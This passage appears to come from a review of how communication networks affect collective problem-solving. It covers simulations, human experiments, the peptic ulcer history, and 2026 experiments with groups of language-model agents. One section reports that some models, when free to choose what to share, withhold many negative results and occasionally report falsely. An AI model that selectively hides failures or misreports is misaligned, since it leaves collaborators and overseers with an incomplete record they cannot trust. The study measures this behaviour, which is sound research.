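A group can also lose its diversity by consulting a common source. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 researchers searching an NK landscape with 20 features and a K of 5. The researchers can ask an AI system for advice, but only on four of the features. A shared AI recommends the choices that one of the most successful researchers made on those four. A personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of the four and recommends the one that works best with the rest of the asking researcher's approach.

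In the first version, researchers sometimes asked the AI instead of copying a colleague. When they did so a quarter of the time, the group with the personalised AI did best. The group with the shared AI started equally well, but its solutions quickly became alike and it settled on a poorer one. When researchers asked three quarters of the time, the group with the personalised AI also settled too early, and a group in which only half of the researchers had access to the personalised AI did best.

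In the second version, asking the AI replaced a researcher's own experiments. The group with the shared AI always did worst. Late in the search, its advice to borrow four features from the leading researcher rarely suited anyone else's approach, so researchers rejected it and lost a turn. The personalised AI also ran out of improvements to suggest, and researchers who used it often fell behind the group with no AI.

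At least some of the damage in this second version comes from lost search time. Researchers copy a colleague in a quarter of the rounds and, without an AI, experiment in the other three quarters. If they replace three quarters of those experiments with questions to the AI, they experiment in only 19 percent of the rounds. O'Brien and colleagues also found that frequent use of the personalised AI helped on a more rugged landscape, with a K of 10. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a shared adviser than against frequent advice. The shared AI has no knowledge of its own and works much like a leaderboard that all researchers consult.

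### Copying theories that only look good

Agents on an NK landscape can measure the height of any solution exactly. Researchers usually have to judge a theory by how well it fits the data they have, and a wrong theory can fit those data well. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) includes this problem in a model of 20 to 200 scientists. Each scientist's theory is a very small neural network, trained to predict the results of experiments in an artificial world that contains a few regular patterns surrounded by noise. The scientists exchange data and copy parts of one another's networks.

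The researchers ran 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings. One setting was success bias, which is how strongly the scientists preferred to copy theories that seemed to perform well. The researchers compared each theory's apparent performance, measured on the scientists' own data, with its actual performance on new data from the artificial world.

Theories looked better than they were even when scientists copied nothing, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. Strong success bias widened the gap but had almost no effect on the average theory's actual performance (a correlation of −0.05). It improved the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and harmed the best quarter (−0.57), because scientists with poor theories gained by copying better ones while the group explored fewer alternatives. Science often depends more on its best theories than on its average ones, so in many fields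 the harm to the best theories would outweigh the improvement in the worst.

Louis and Dubova then had an optimizer choose the social settings that made theories look most successful. It favoured strong success bias and the largest networks allowed, which are the most prone to fitting noise. Compared with randomly chosen settings, its choices ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success.

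The study did not compare network shapes, so it provides no direct evidence for cutting links. For research agents, it suggests scoring shared results on data that none of the agents have used. This would make copying less misleading but would not restore the lost diversity. Even in communities that were good at recognising better theories, the best theories were worse with strong success bias than without it.

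### Trapped, but able to escape

In both landscape and bandit models, early convergence does the most harm when good options are rare and hidden, because the first good solution that anyone finds is then unlikely to be the best one. A group that shares everything loses almost nothing when the landscape is smooth or one of two methods is clearly better. The case against early convergence also has a limit on the most rugged landscapes, where a solution's prospects are hard to judge from its neighbours. With a K of 15, all of Wu's communities scored poorly, and putting more agents on one solution helped more than splitting them up.

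The permanent lock-in of the bandit model does not carry over to NK landscapes. In the bandit model, a group that has wrongly abandoned a slightly better method learns almost nothing from one more trial. On an NK landscape, a single agent that lands on a better point sees immediately that it is better, and everyone else can copy it in the next round. Groups get stuck in these models only because the agents change one feature at a time and refuse every change that makes things worse.

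A large population could escape a local peak by trying bigger changes. With 20 features, there are 190 ways to change two of them and 1,140 ways to change three, so 1,330 agents could test all of these in one round. A million agents starting at random points would occupy about 61 percent of the landscape before moving. There would therefore be about a 61 percent chance that one of them started on the highest peak, and if one did, full sharing would be the quickest way to tell the others.

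But this advantage disappears quickly as problems grow. With 40 features there are about 1.1 trillion points, and a million agents would occupy fewer than one in a million of them. Copies of one model may also start from nearly the same point and try similar changes, in which case most would add little to the search. An operator could instruct some agents to start elsewhere or make larger changes, which would protect diversity without delaying news of a discovery.

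Lock-in could return when a problem has both many possible approaches and noisy results. An agent might find a better approach, get a poor first result and move on, leaving the others with a misleading record of failure. Wu suspects that many real scientific problems have both features and leaves modeling them together to future work.

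## Experiments with human groups and the record of real science

People copy selectively and imprecisely, while agents in landscape models copy by a fixed rule, so a well-connected group of people might keep more variety than a similarly connected group of simulated agents. Several teams have tested this by placing volunteers in networks of different shapes and giving them a problem to solve.

### Guessing numbers and searching a map

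In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had small groups guess numbers from 0 to 100 over 15 rounds. A hidden curve determined how many points each number earned, and the experimenters added random noise to the scores. After each round, participants saw their own score and their network neighbours' guesses and scores. The researchers measured how quickly groups found the best number and converged on it.

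Group members tended to cluster around the same number even when another was just as good. Complete networks were quickest when the curve had a single broad peak, but groups with mostly local links did better when the best number sat on a narrow, easily missed peak. Jonard and colleagues count this as some support for the idea that less communication can help, but note how sensitive the effect is to the task.

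Mason and Watts moved the search onto a two-dimensional map with many peaks. Groups of 16 played for 15 rounds. In each round, every player picked a point, learned its payoff, and saw where three other players had searched and what they had earned. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated the game with language models in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, which describes the eight original networks. Every player had three links in each network, but the average path length ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 across the networks.

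Lazer and Friedman's model predicted that groups with longer paths would do better on a map like this, but over 256 experiments, groups with shorter paths earned more. According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts attributed the difference to how people copy. Their players copied only partly and imprecisely, which left enough variety for fast communication to remain an advantage. A player who lands near a colleague's best point instead of exactly on it explores a little while copying.

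This result does not test Zollman's claim directly, because he compared networks with different numbers of links. Mason and Watts gave every network 24 of the 120 possible links, a density of 20 percent, and varied only the arrangement. Their networks with longer paths also tended to be more clustered, since a link that joins two of a player's neighbours can't serve as a shortcut to someone far away. In Zollman's regression on six-agent networks, more clustered groups were less reliable even after he allowed for density. If anything, his simulations agree with this experiment, although he measured how often groups ended up right and Mason and Watts measured how much players earned during the game.

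### A remedy that needs two discoveries

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, designed a task in which players eventually have to combine two separate lines of work. Players mixed three ingredients at a time to make a remedy for a virus. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures. One of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. Mixtures containing A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and the B line worked the same way. To get further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

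Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students took part, which makes 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 trials. In half of the groups, everyone saw the other five members' remedies after every trial. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. Partners saw each other's remedies, and from the 36th trial on, individuals occasionally visited another pair.

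Among the 12 fully connected groups, six found A3 and four found B3, but none found both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups found both and then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but they stopped improving after an average of only 35 trials. Players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials in almost 70 percent of cases. Once a group had refined its A remedies, a crude B remedy scored so much lower that nobody had a reason to start on the B line.

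Separating the pairs did not guarantee that they would follow different lines. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had followed the same line. That is about what chance would produce, because three pairs that each pick one of two lines at random will all pick the same one a quarter of the time. Ten pairs would all pick the same line about once in 500 times.

Derex and Boyd warn that their setup made learning from others unusually easy. They expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best outside the laboratory, because small isolated groups can lose skills and discoveries. The pairs also had fewer contacts and had them later, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having fewer links from the benefit of starting apart.

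### Data scientists with a leaderboard

Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran a comparison much closer to Zollman's in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. They recruited 180 people trained in statistics and gave them prediction problems, such as forecasting a large company's weekly sales. Participants chose which of 14 variables to include in a model. This gives 16,384 possible models, many of which are local peaks because the variables interact.

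Each of eight trials gave two groups the same problem and the same starting models. One group formed a complete network, and the other formed a ring in which each person was linked to the four nearest people. Seven trials used groups of ten, and one used groups of 20. The ring of ten has a density of 44 percent. In each of 15 rounds, everyone chose whether to change one variable or copy a better model from a neighbour.

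The ring did better in all eight trials, on both the best model and the average model. If the two networks were equally good, one of them would win all eight trials less than 1 percent of the time. Only the ring groups found the best possible model, which they did in four trials. After the first round, the average model in the complete networks was 69 percent better, because 64 percent of their members had immediately copied the leader. They improved little after that.

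The two kinds of group chose to explore equally often, but members of the ring were working on more varied models when they explored, and they found 36 percent more distinct solutions.

Two features of the design limit what the experiment shows about full sharing. To keep the amount of information equal, Brackbill and Centola showed members of the complete network only the four best models in the group. Everyone therefore saw the same few models, whereas a full feed would have included the mediocre ones too. The software also discouraged people from taking a step backwards by restoring the previous model when a change made it worse. Lazer and Friedman's agents behave in the same way, and the experiment confirms their prediction for skilled people under those rules. It doesn't show whether people would have escaped the local peaks if the software had let them.

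### Contact every third round

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied when group members had contact rather than who was linked to whom. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, with 17 rounds for each map. Depending on the group, members saw one another's routes after every round, only every third round, or never.

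| Contact | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Average route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Good |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

The difference between constant and intermittent contact was statistically significant after the researchers controlled for map difficulty and player skill, but the difference between intermittent contact and none was not. Groups in intermittent contact therefore found the best route about as often as isolated players did, while their average stayed as high as under constant contact. Constant contact may even be worse than isolation for finding the best answer. This fits the finding in *Copy or collaborate?* that simulated groups often do worse than individuals working alone when their members only copy.

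Players in constant contact were less likely to improve a route that was already nearly right. Bernstein and colleagues counted the rounds in which a player had 22 or 23 of the 25 legs right and nobody in the group had yet found the best route. Players in constant contact were in this position in 18.5 percent of rounds and improved their route in 2.9 percent of those. With intermittent contact, the figures were 10.6 percent and 8.9 percent. That works out to about five such improvements per thousand rounds with constant contact and about nine with intermittent contact.

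Even the player with the best route gained from seeing the others' routes after two rounds apart. By then the routes differed enough that a worse one often had a stretch that was better than the leader's.

The researchers then gave players a button that reloaded their own best route so far. Players in the three conditions then performed almost identically, finding the shortest route in 39.1, 39.3 and 38.1 percent of trials. Players with the button tried 20 to 30 percent fewer different routes. A saved best answer evidently narrows the search much as a successful colleague does. Research agents that begin every session from the best script so far might therefore lose variety even if they never see one another's work.

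### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | What players had to do | What varied | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason and colleagues | Find the best number | Network shape | Depended on the problem |
| Mason and Watts | Find a high point on a map | Path length, with density fixed | Shorter paths |
| Derex and Boyd | Combine two lines of discovery | Number and timing of contacts | Partial contact |
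| Brackbill and Centola | Improve a model one variable at a time | A common leaderboard or four neighbours | Four neighbours |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Improve a route | Frequency of contact | Contact every third round |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard it is to leave a mediocre solution. Derex and Boyd point out that Mason and Watts's players could jump to any point on the map at any time, so a group stuck on a low peak needed only one player to try somewhere else and get lucky. In the remedy task, someone who switched to the other line had to work through several discoveries before it did as well as the first, so keeping some people on each line from the start was far more valuable. A research group comparing settings of a finished training recipe faces a problem more like the map, while one developing two different architectures whose best ideas might later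 fit together faces one more like the remedy task.

The effect of a fast network also depends on how people copy. In the remedy task and the data science contests, most people copied the leading solution exactly and almost at once, so a fast network quickly brought everyone to the same solution. Mason and Watts's players copied less exactly. Software agents can copy a colleague's code perfectly and without effort, so they are more like the data scientists unless they are instructed to change something.

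The choice of score also affects which groups seem to do better. Mason and Watts counted payoffs throughout a short game, so a group that found a decent point early could beat one that found a better point in round 14. In the route task, isolated players did well when judged by their best route and poorly when judged by their average route. For a research group, the best result usually matters more than the average, because others can copy it once they know about it. But the ring of data scientists won on both scores, so the choice of score does not explain every difference.

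All five experiments differ most from Zollman's model in their treatment of noise. Only Mason, Jones and Goldstone added noise, and their players could easily try any number again. In the other four, scores were exact, so no group could abandon a good solution because of an unlucky test. The experiments test landscape models. They support the claim that people who share everything can converge too early, but they give almost no evidence on whether people drop a good theory after a few misleading results, as happens in the bandit model.

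Studies of ordinary teams also have mixed results. *Patterns of ties in problem-solving networks and their dynamic properties* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies, covering teams of 3 to 15 members, that found denser teams performed modestly better. It also cites some studies that found an intermediate density was best and others that found density made no difference. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (2023) reports that teams with more interaction did better when refining their work and teams with less did better when innovating, though both effects were modest.

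### The ulcer story

Zollman's main historical example is the search for the cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century onwards, doctors attributed ulcers to either excess acid or bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients. According to Zollman, this study led researchers to abandon the bacterial explanation for almost three decades.

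In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. He and Barry Marshall later showed that the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most ulcers, and they received a Nobel Prize for this work in 2005. Palmer had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. In 1940, researchers using a silver stain had seen similar bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined.

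Zollman reads this as a case of too much communication. A single misleading result reached everyone and changed their minds. If fewer researchers had heard of Palmer's study, or if some had been more stubborn, someone might have kept testing the bacterial explanation.

*Rethinking the History of Peptic Ulcer Disease and Its Relevance for Network Epistemology* (2021) casts doubt on this reading. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann used digital text analysis to study what researchers wrote about the causes of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial explanation. If so, the rapid spread of Palmer's result can't have caused the neglect of that explanation. They also suspect that other historical examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

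In an earlier article, Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued that people gave Palmer's study more weight than its methods deserved and that the bacterial explanation was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. The study would have done less damage if fewer people had read it, but also if its readers had asked which stain Palmer used. Šešelja co-wrote both articles, as well as the robustness study with Frey, so the criticism comes largely from one group of researchers. Even so, the finding about the decade before Palmer removes the step that Zollman's account most depends on.

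The case fits the bandit model poorly in other ways. Palmer's stain produced a systematic error, so repeating his test on more patients would have given the same wrong answer in any network. Some evidence also kept arriving, because pathologists continued to examine stomach samples for other reasons, which is how Warren found the bacteria. One part of the model does fit well. Treatments that reduced acid relieved many patients, so doctors who believed the acid explanation had results that seemed good enough to keep using those treatments.

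Any single case like this is also subject to selection bias, because people remember the neglected theory that turned out to be right. To judge whether wide communication does more harm than good, a historian would have to count the bad theories that scientists dropped early because a negative result reached everyone.

### Claims that a robot could check

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans avoided this problem by studying thousands of claims at once, whether they turned out right or wrong. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (Wu, Li and Evans, 2018) describes the work, which Evans helped carry out. The researchers collected 51,292 published claims that a drug affects a gene in a particular direction and compared them with the results of a large, partly automated experiment that had tested about 1.4 million drug-gene combinations.

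The scientists who had published on a claim counted as its community. In a centralised community, a few scientists had worked together on several of the papers. These communities drew more on the same earlier literature, used the same methods more often, and more often agreed with their own previous findings. Their claims were much less likely to replicate.

There is less evidence for this comparison than the headline number suggests. Most of the claims came from a single paper, and one paper is too few to form a community. Danchev and colleagues' 2019 analysis of communities covers about 2,500 claims with at least two published findings. They also report that claims from a single paper agreed with the automated experiment 19 percent more often than expected by chance, and claims from several papers 45 percent more often. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 22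 to 74 percent.

Nobody assigned scientists to communities, so something else could explain the difference. Centralised groups may choose different drugs and genes, including ones whose effects are harder to measure. The automated experiment is also an imperfect test, because it measures gene activity in particular cells under particular conditions, and a drug can affect a gene in one tissue but not another. Claims that independent teams have confirmed with several methods are likely to hold under more conditions, and so pass this test more often, even if a centralised group was right about the cells it studied.

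The study also does not measure who saw whose results. All these papers were public, so scientists in both kinds of community could read them. The communities differed in how much they shared people, methods and reading, so the result is mainly evidence about correlated errors. Five papers by overlapping teams using one method provide less information than five by separate teams. This is a good reason to have someone else repeat an experiment in a different way, but it gives little reason to hide results from anyone.

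Wu and colleagues also describe a study of millions of biomedical papers and patents, in which sharing too little did harm. As fields grew and became more densely connected, scientists concentrated on popular drugs and mechanisms. This worked well in young fields, but in mature ones researchers kept returning to ideas that others had already tested and found false, because the failures had never been published. A community that limits what its members see risks repeating failures for the same reason.

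### The experiment nobody has run

No study has varied who sees whose results in a working science and then measured whether the field reached the truth. Such a study would need many separate communities working on the same question, probably for years, and someone would need to know the right answer at the end. Human scientists also read journals and talk to friends, so the experimenter could not easily control whose results they saw.

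The nearest attempt is a field experiment by Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani, which Wu and colleagues summarise. In it, 733 programmers competed to write software that compares and labels genetic sequences for scientists at Harvard Medical School. Under one set of rules, they could see how well each other's code was doing during the contest and reuse it, while under another they worked without communicating. Sharing led programmers to converge on the most successful early approaches, and those who worked apart tried a much wider range. The contest with sharing still produced better results.

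Wu and colleagues attribute this to the problem being relatively simple and suggest that a complex one might reverse the outcome. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that contact in the open contest was closer to intermittent than to constant, which would make its success consistent with their own experiment. The contest also had a reliable score for every program, which scientists choosing between theories often lack.

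## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

An experimenter can run copies of a language model on the same problem, connected in any network, as often as the computing budget allows. Several teams did this in 2026. How relevant their results are to Zollman's worry depends on whether the models behave like his simulated scientists, who always use the method that looks best and learn from everything their neighbours find.

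### Do language models choose greedily?

Bandit tasks with a single model test the first habit. The model chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and sees the results of its earlier choices. He et al. summarise three such studies. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that language models did not explore reliably without extra prompting, such as a request for step-by-step reasoning. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that models that reason before answering explored much as people do while the payoffs stayed fixed, but did worse when the payoffs changed over time. Harris and Slivkins, also in 2025, tested exploring and exploiting separately. When there were very many options, models could suggest good ones to try, but simple baseline methods were better at using the results to pick the best one.

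A language model that explores too little behaves much like Zollman's greedy agent, so a group of such models could lock in on the worse option. An agent that exploits poorly, sometimes picking the worse-looking option by mistake, wastes trials but also keeps evidence about that option coming in, as random exploration does in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model.

He and colleagues warn that results of this kind depend on the model version, so an operator would have to test its own agents. It could also avoid relying on their judgement by letting the models propose methods while a fixed rule, such as Thompson sampling, decides how many runs each method gets. Harris and Slivkins's results suggest that proposing methods is what the models do best.

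### Sixteen copies on a map

He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's map search with 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They kept the 15 rounds, the three neighbours per player and the eight original networks, but made 60 new maps of varying difficulty. Each map was a grid of 101 by 101 points with payoffs up to 100. The eight networks and 60 maps gave 480 games for each kind of agent.

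The standard prompt left the first move open, and in 7,677 of 7,680 cases the agent picked the exact centre of the grid. That is a reasonable opening for an agent searching alone, but when 16 agents all make it, the group learns the height of only one point. He and colleagues then added a sentence to the first prompt telling the agent to choose its first point at random. The average payoff over the whole game rose by 9.4 points. The share of games in which at least one agent came within a point of the maximum rose from 25–54 percent, depending on the difficulty, to 62–76 percent.

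The choice of network mattered much less. With random starts, each additional link in the average path length lowered performance by about 1.4 points, so the best and worst of the eight networks differed by only about 2.3 points. When all the agents started at the centre, the network had no detectable effect. They had all seen the same point, so at first they could learn nothing from their neighbours, and they spent several rounds spreading out.

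Even with random starts, the network made no difference by the last round, when nearly all the agents in a game were within a few cells of one another. Shorter paths between agents had helped them earn more in earlier rounds, and Mason and Watts found an effect in the same direction in people.

The researchers counted a move as copying if it landed within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, agents copied in 77 percent of rounds with the standard prompt and 86 percent with random starts, compared with 54 percent for people. The measure overstates active imitation, because two agents that stay on the same peak count as copying each other in every round.

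Agents could copy often and still do well. He and colleagues also ran two standard search algorithms, which fit a smooth surface to the points seen so far and use it to choose the next one. The algorithms copied in about 75 percent of rounds and came within a point of the maximum in at least 91 percent of games. Among the algorithms, agents that copied more also earned more, with a correlation of almost 0.9. The correlation was 0.69 for people, but only 0.25 for the language model with the standard prompt and 0.42 with random starts. He and colleagues conclude that the model tended to follow its neighbours' positions with little regard for what those positions had earned. But agents in a group that settled on a mediocre peak would also copy often and earn little, even if each had copied the best neighbour it could see.

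Like the original, the experiment used exact payoffs, so it tests landscape models, and gave every network the same number of links, so it doesn't show whether cutting links would have helped. For someone running copies of a single model, the more useful result is how much it helped to make the agents start differently. In the standard groups, all 16 agents started with the same opinion about where to look, and none of the eight networks made up for that.

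### Five agents and a formula

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, asked teams to find a formula that fits a set of measurements, a problem closer to research. Each agent saw a description of the variables, five rows of data and its own earlier answers. Depending on the team, it also saw some of its colleagues' answers and the reasoning behind them. Every team could make 50 calls to the model per problem. The main experiment used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on 100 problems.

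The score compares a formula's error with the error of simply predicting the average every time:

score = −log₁₀(mean squared error ÷ variance of the true values).

A formula that does no better than the average scores 0, and each additional point means one-tenth the error. A tiny added constant keeps a perfect formula's score finite. A program picked each team's answer by choosing the formula, out of all 50, that best fitted the training data. It then scored that formula on data not used in the choice.

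| How the team used its 50 calls | Score compared with five independent agents | 95% interval | Distinct formulas per problem (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50 rounds | −0.43 | −0.63 to −0.27 | 2 |
| Five agents in a ring | −0.33 | −0.49 to −0.18 | 2 |
| Five agents in a star | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.13 | 5 |
| Five agents in a complete network | +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.34 | 7 |
| Five independent agents | 0 | | 8.5 |
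| Ten independent agents, 5 rounds each | +0.26 | +0.04 to +0.58 | 15.5 |

Ten independent attempts beat one long attempt by 0.70 points on average, about one fifth of the error. The median gain was only 0.11, so a minority of problems accounted for much of the average. Ten agents with five rounds each also make more fresh starts and have less time to refine each one, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

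The ring did worse than independent work on 75 of the 100 problems, although Zollman's simulations might suggest that the sparsest network would do best. The most likely explanation is the order in which the agents wrote. In Zollman's cycle, everyone acts at the same time and information moves one link per round. In Shi and colleagues' ring, the agents took turns, and each read the latest answer of the agent before it, so a formula could pass through the whole ring in one round. In the complete network, all five agents wrote their first answers before seeing anyone else's, and then saw only answers from the previous round.

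The ring therefore had few links but passed answers on quickly, and its 50 calls formed nearly one long chain, much like the single agent's. Both produced a median of two distinct formulas and scored well below the independent agents. One formula (ignoring its numerical constants) made up at least 80 percent of the answers on 72 problems with the ring, 81 with the single agent, 46 with the complete network and none with the independent agents.

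This explanation is still an inference. Shi and colleagues checked whether communication did more harm on problems where it removed more distinct formulas, and found a correlation of −0.02 for the ring. They suggest running the same ring with all agents writing at once, to separate the effect of the links from that of the timing.

The agents also received no scores for the formulas they exchanged. An agent could check a colleague's formula against five rows of data but did not learn how well it fitted the rest. Agents in Zollman's model, and in Lazer and Friedman's, share results, whereas these teams shared guesses and arguments, so an agent had little basis for choosing which to adopt.

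The comparison between teams also depended on how the program picked the final answer. When it chose the best-fitting formula from the last round only, the complete network's score went from 0.10 above independent work to 0.75 below it. When it chose the most common formula in the last round, the score was 0.78 below. The 0.10 lead is too uncertain to establish that the complete network was ever ahead, but the fall is clear. The score may have fallen because the connected agents' last five answers resembled one another, so there was less to gain from choosing among them. The ring's deficit hardly changed, going from 0.33 to 0.39, perhaps because its answers had been much alike from the start.

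An operator can avoid this loss by archiving every candidate and scoring all of them at the end. If the agents in a complete network drift away from a good formula, the operator can still recover it. This works only if the score is reliable, and Zollman's researchers have no reliable score for a method they have stopped trying.

None of the teams was good at the task. Even with ten independent attempts, the chosen formula beat the simple average on only 38 of the 100 problems. Shi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 41 problems, using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with its reasoning switched off. The ring again did worse than independent agents, by 1.18 points, but the results for the star and the complete network were too imprecise to interpret.

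### How many contacts a search needs

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, asked when communication should help. In their model, agents build up candidate answers one claim at a time and test them. When a test fails, the agent can discard candidates and tell its contacts about the failure so that they can do the same. How much sharing a failure helps depends on how many other candidates it rules out.

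| Type of task | Example | What a failed test rules out | What contacts can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | Guessing a password | Only that guess | Prevent repeated guesses |
| Chain | Following pointers, each of which reveals the next | Only a choice at the current step | Nothing, since the steps must happen in order |
| Hierarchical | Tracing a fault to one part of a system | Everything further down that branch | Help, but deeper searches need more contacts |
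| Factorizable | Finding the combination of settings that causes a failure | Every candidate that includes the wrong setting | Help, and deeper searches need fewer contacts |

In the last two types, two processes compete. Branching adds wrong candidates, because every surviving candidate produces several longer ones. Pruning removes them as results arrive. Zheng and colleagues approximate the growth of the wrong candidates in one round by the factor

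*b* × (1 − *mq*)^*d*,

where *b* is the number of new candidates each old one produces, *m* is the number of tests per agent per round, *q* is the chance that one shared result rules out a given wrong candidate, and *d* is the number of contacts each agent has. If the factor averages more than 1 over the search, wrong candidates multiply. If it averages less than 1, they die out. The number of contacts at which the two processes balance is the critical degree.

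For example, a factorizable task might have 16 possible claims, four of which are in the right answer. Each candidate produces two longer candidates per round, and each agent runs one test. A candidate with *t* claims has a *t*/16 chance of containing any particular claim that a colleague has just refuted.

1. Getting from one claim to four takes three rounds of branching. Without communication, the wrong candidates double each time, so there are eight times as many at the end.
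2. One contact reduces their number by the factor 15/16 × 14/16 × 13/16, or about 0.67. With *d* contacts, the total change is 8 × 0.67^*d*.
3. Three contacts leave 2.4 times as many wrong candidates as at the start, and ten contacts leave 0.14 times as many.
4. The two processes balance at about 5.1 contacts. Zheng and colleagues use a simpler approximation, 2 × 16 × ln 2 ÷ (1 × 4), which gives 5.5.

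(When they compare theory with experiment, they list a prediction of 6.1 for the same settings and don't explain the difference.)

If the right answer contained eight claims instead of four, the approximation would give 2.8 contacts, because longer candidate answers are more likely to contain a claim that a colleague has refuted. In a hierarchical task with the same branching, the requirement would rise from 2.4 contacts to 4.9, because the agents spread over more and more branches and a failure on one branch is irrelevant to the others.

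These thresholds are low. In a group of 40, 5.5 contacts per agent is a density of 14 percent. The theory implies that the group can manage without contacts beyond the threshold, not that those contacts do harm. But Zheng and colleagues describe one way sharing could backfire even when every report is correct. An agent with few candidates may have to discard all of them after hearing other agents' reports. It then has nothing to test, so the whole group gets fewer results.

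### Withheld failures and herding

The researchers tested the theory with groups of 40 agents on three factorizable tasks. The first was an abstract puzzle like the example above. In the second, agents looked for the combination of inputs that triggers a fault in aircraft collision-avoidance software. In the third, they had to find which four of 16 possible forces govern a moving object. Results from simple programs that followed fixed rules matched the theory closely in all three, although the physics task needed about 17 percent more contacts than predicted.

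On the puzzle, language models came close to the prediction when the software passed on every result automatically. When the agents could choose what to report, the two Qwen models needed far more contacts, GPT-5.4 nano needed slightly more, and GPT-6 Luna needed about the same number. In the next table, the first two columns of figures show the contacts needed on the puzzle, while the disclosure rates cover all three tasks.

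| Model | Automatic reports | Agents choose what to report | Negative results disclosed | Rough prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 52% | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 16.0 | 36% | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.4 | 7.9 | 73% | 8.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.9 | 7.1 | 84% | 8.2 |

The last column is a check that is not in the study. It predicts the number of contacts an agent needs by dividing the first figure by the disclosure rate, because an agent whose contacts pass on only half of their failures needs twice as many contacts to hear of the same number. The prediction is close for the smallest model and somewhat too high for the other three, so withheld failures can account for most of the extra contacts. Zheng and colleagues also found, across models and tasks, that the less a model reported, the more its need for contacts rose, with a correlation of −0.91.

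The two Qwen models withheld negative results more often than positive ones. GPT-5.4 nano had a slight tendency to do the same, and GPT-6 Luna disclosed both equally often. At most 1.2 percent of reports were outright false, although the prompt explicitly allowed false reports. Selfishness seems to explain little, because the need for contacts was about the same whether the prompt asked agents to help the team or to do well individually.

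These agents therefore nearly satisfy Zollman's assumption that everyone reports honestly, but not his assumption that neighbours see all the results. A network in which agents choose what to post can be sparser in practice than designed. The missing results are also the ones that would keep others away from dead ends, like the unpublished failures in mature biomedical fields. An operator who wants every result shared can have the software post results automatically.

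GPT-6 Luna had a different problem at higher reasoning effort, when its agents increasingly ran the same tests as each other. The average number of different claims tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the software task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in the physics task. Each agent was looking for the most informative test, and agents with the same model and similar information tend to find the same one.

When agents duplicated more tests, the group usually needed more contacts between agents to keep wrong candidates under control. But the share of agents that completed the task often rose with reasoning effort. Both can happen because the critical degree measures how fast wrong candidates accumulate, and an agent that chooses its tests well can succeed while many wrong candidates remain. More reasoning thus helped individual agents but reduced what they gained from one another.

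The thresholds are approximate. Zheng and colleagues tested only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 39 contacts, and they estimated values near six by drawing a straight line between the results for 0 and 8. Each figure is also based on six versions of the task.

### When a failure is final

In Zheng and colleagues' puzzle, a true claim never fails a test, so hearing about failures from an extra contact cannot lead anyone to discard the right answer. In Zollman's model, however, the better method often produces a batch of bad results, and sharing that batch can lead everyone to abandon it.

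Suppose the puzzle included noise, so that a true claim failed its test 5 percent of the time, while agents still treated every failure as final. Forty agents running one test each per round would run 160 tests in four rounds. If they chose claims at random, about 40 of those tests would fall on the four true claims, or about ten on each.

- If everyone sees every result, the right answer survives only if all 40 tests of true claims pass. The chance of that is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13 percent.
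- If each agent sees only its own results and those of five contacts, it hears of about 24 tests, six of them on true claims. The right answer survives for that agent with a probability of 0.95⁶, or 74 percent.
- If everyone sees everything but a claim must fail twice before anyone discards it, the right answer survives with a probability of about 70 percent.

Noise can make full sharing risky on a puzzle where it was harmless before. Sparse links protect the right answer from being discarded, but a stricter rule for discarding claims works almost as well and lets every agent keep all the evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues recommended a similar remedy for scientists. Agents would do even better if they weighed failures against successes instead of treating each failure as a veto, provided they kept testing claims that looked weaker.

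Research produces both conclusive and noisy results. A counterexample disproves a general claim, and a computer-checked proof is nearly as conclusive. A comparison between two training recipes is noisy, especially if each was run only once, so the case for telling everyone at once is much stronger for a counterexample than for such a comparison.

### Groups that generate ideas

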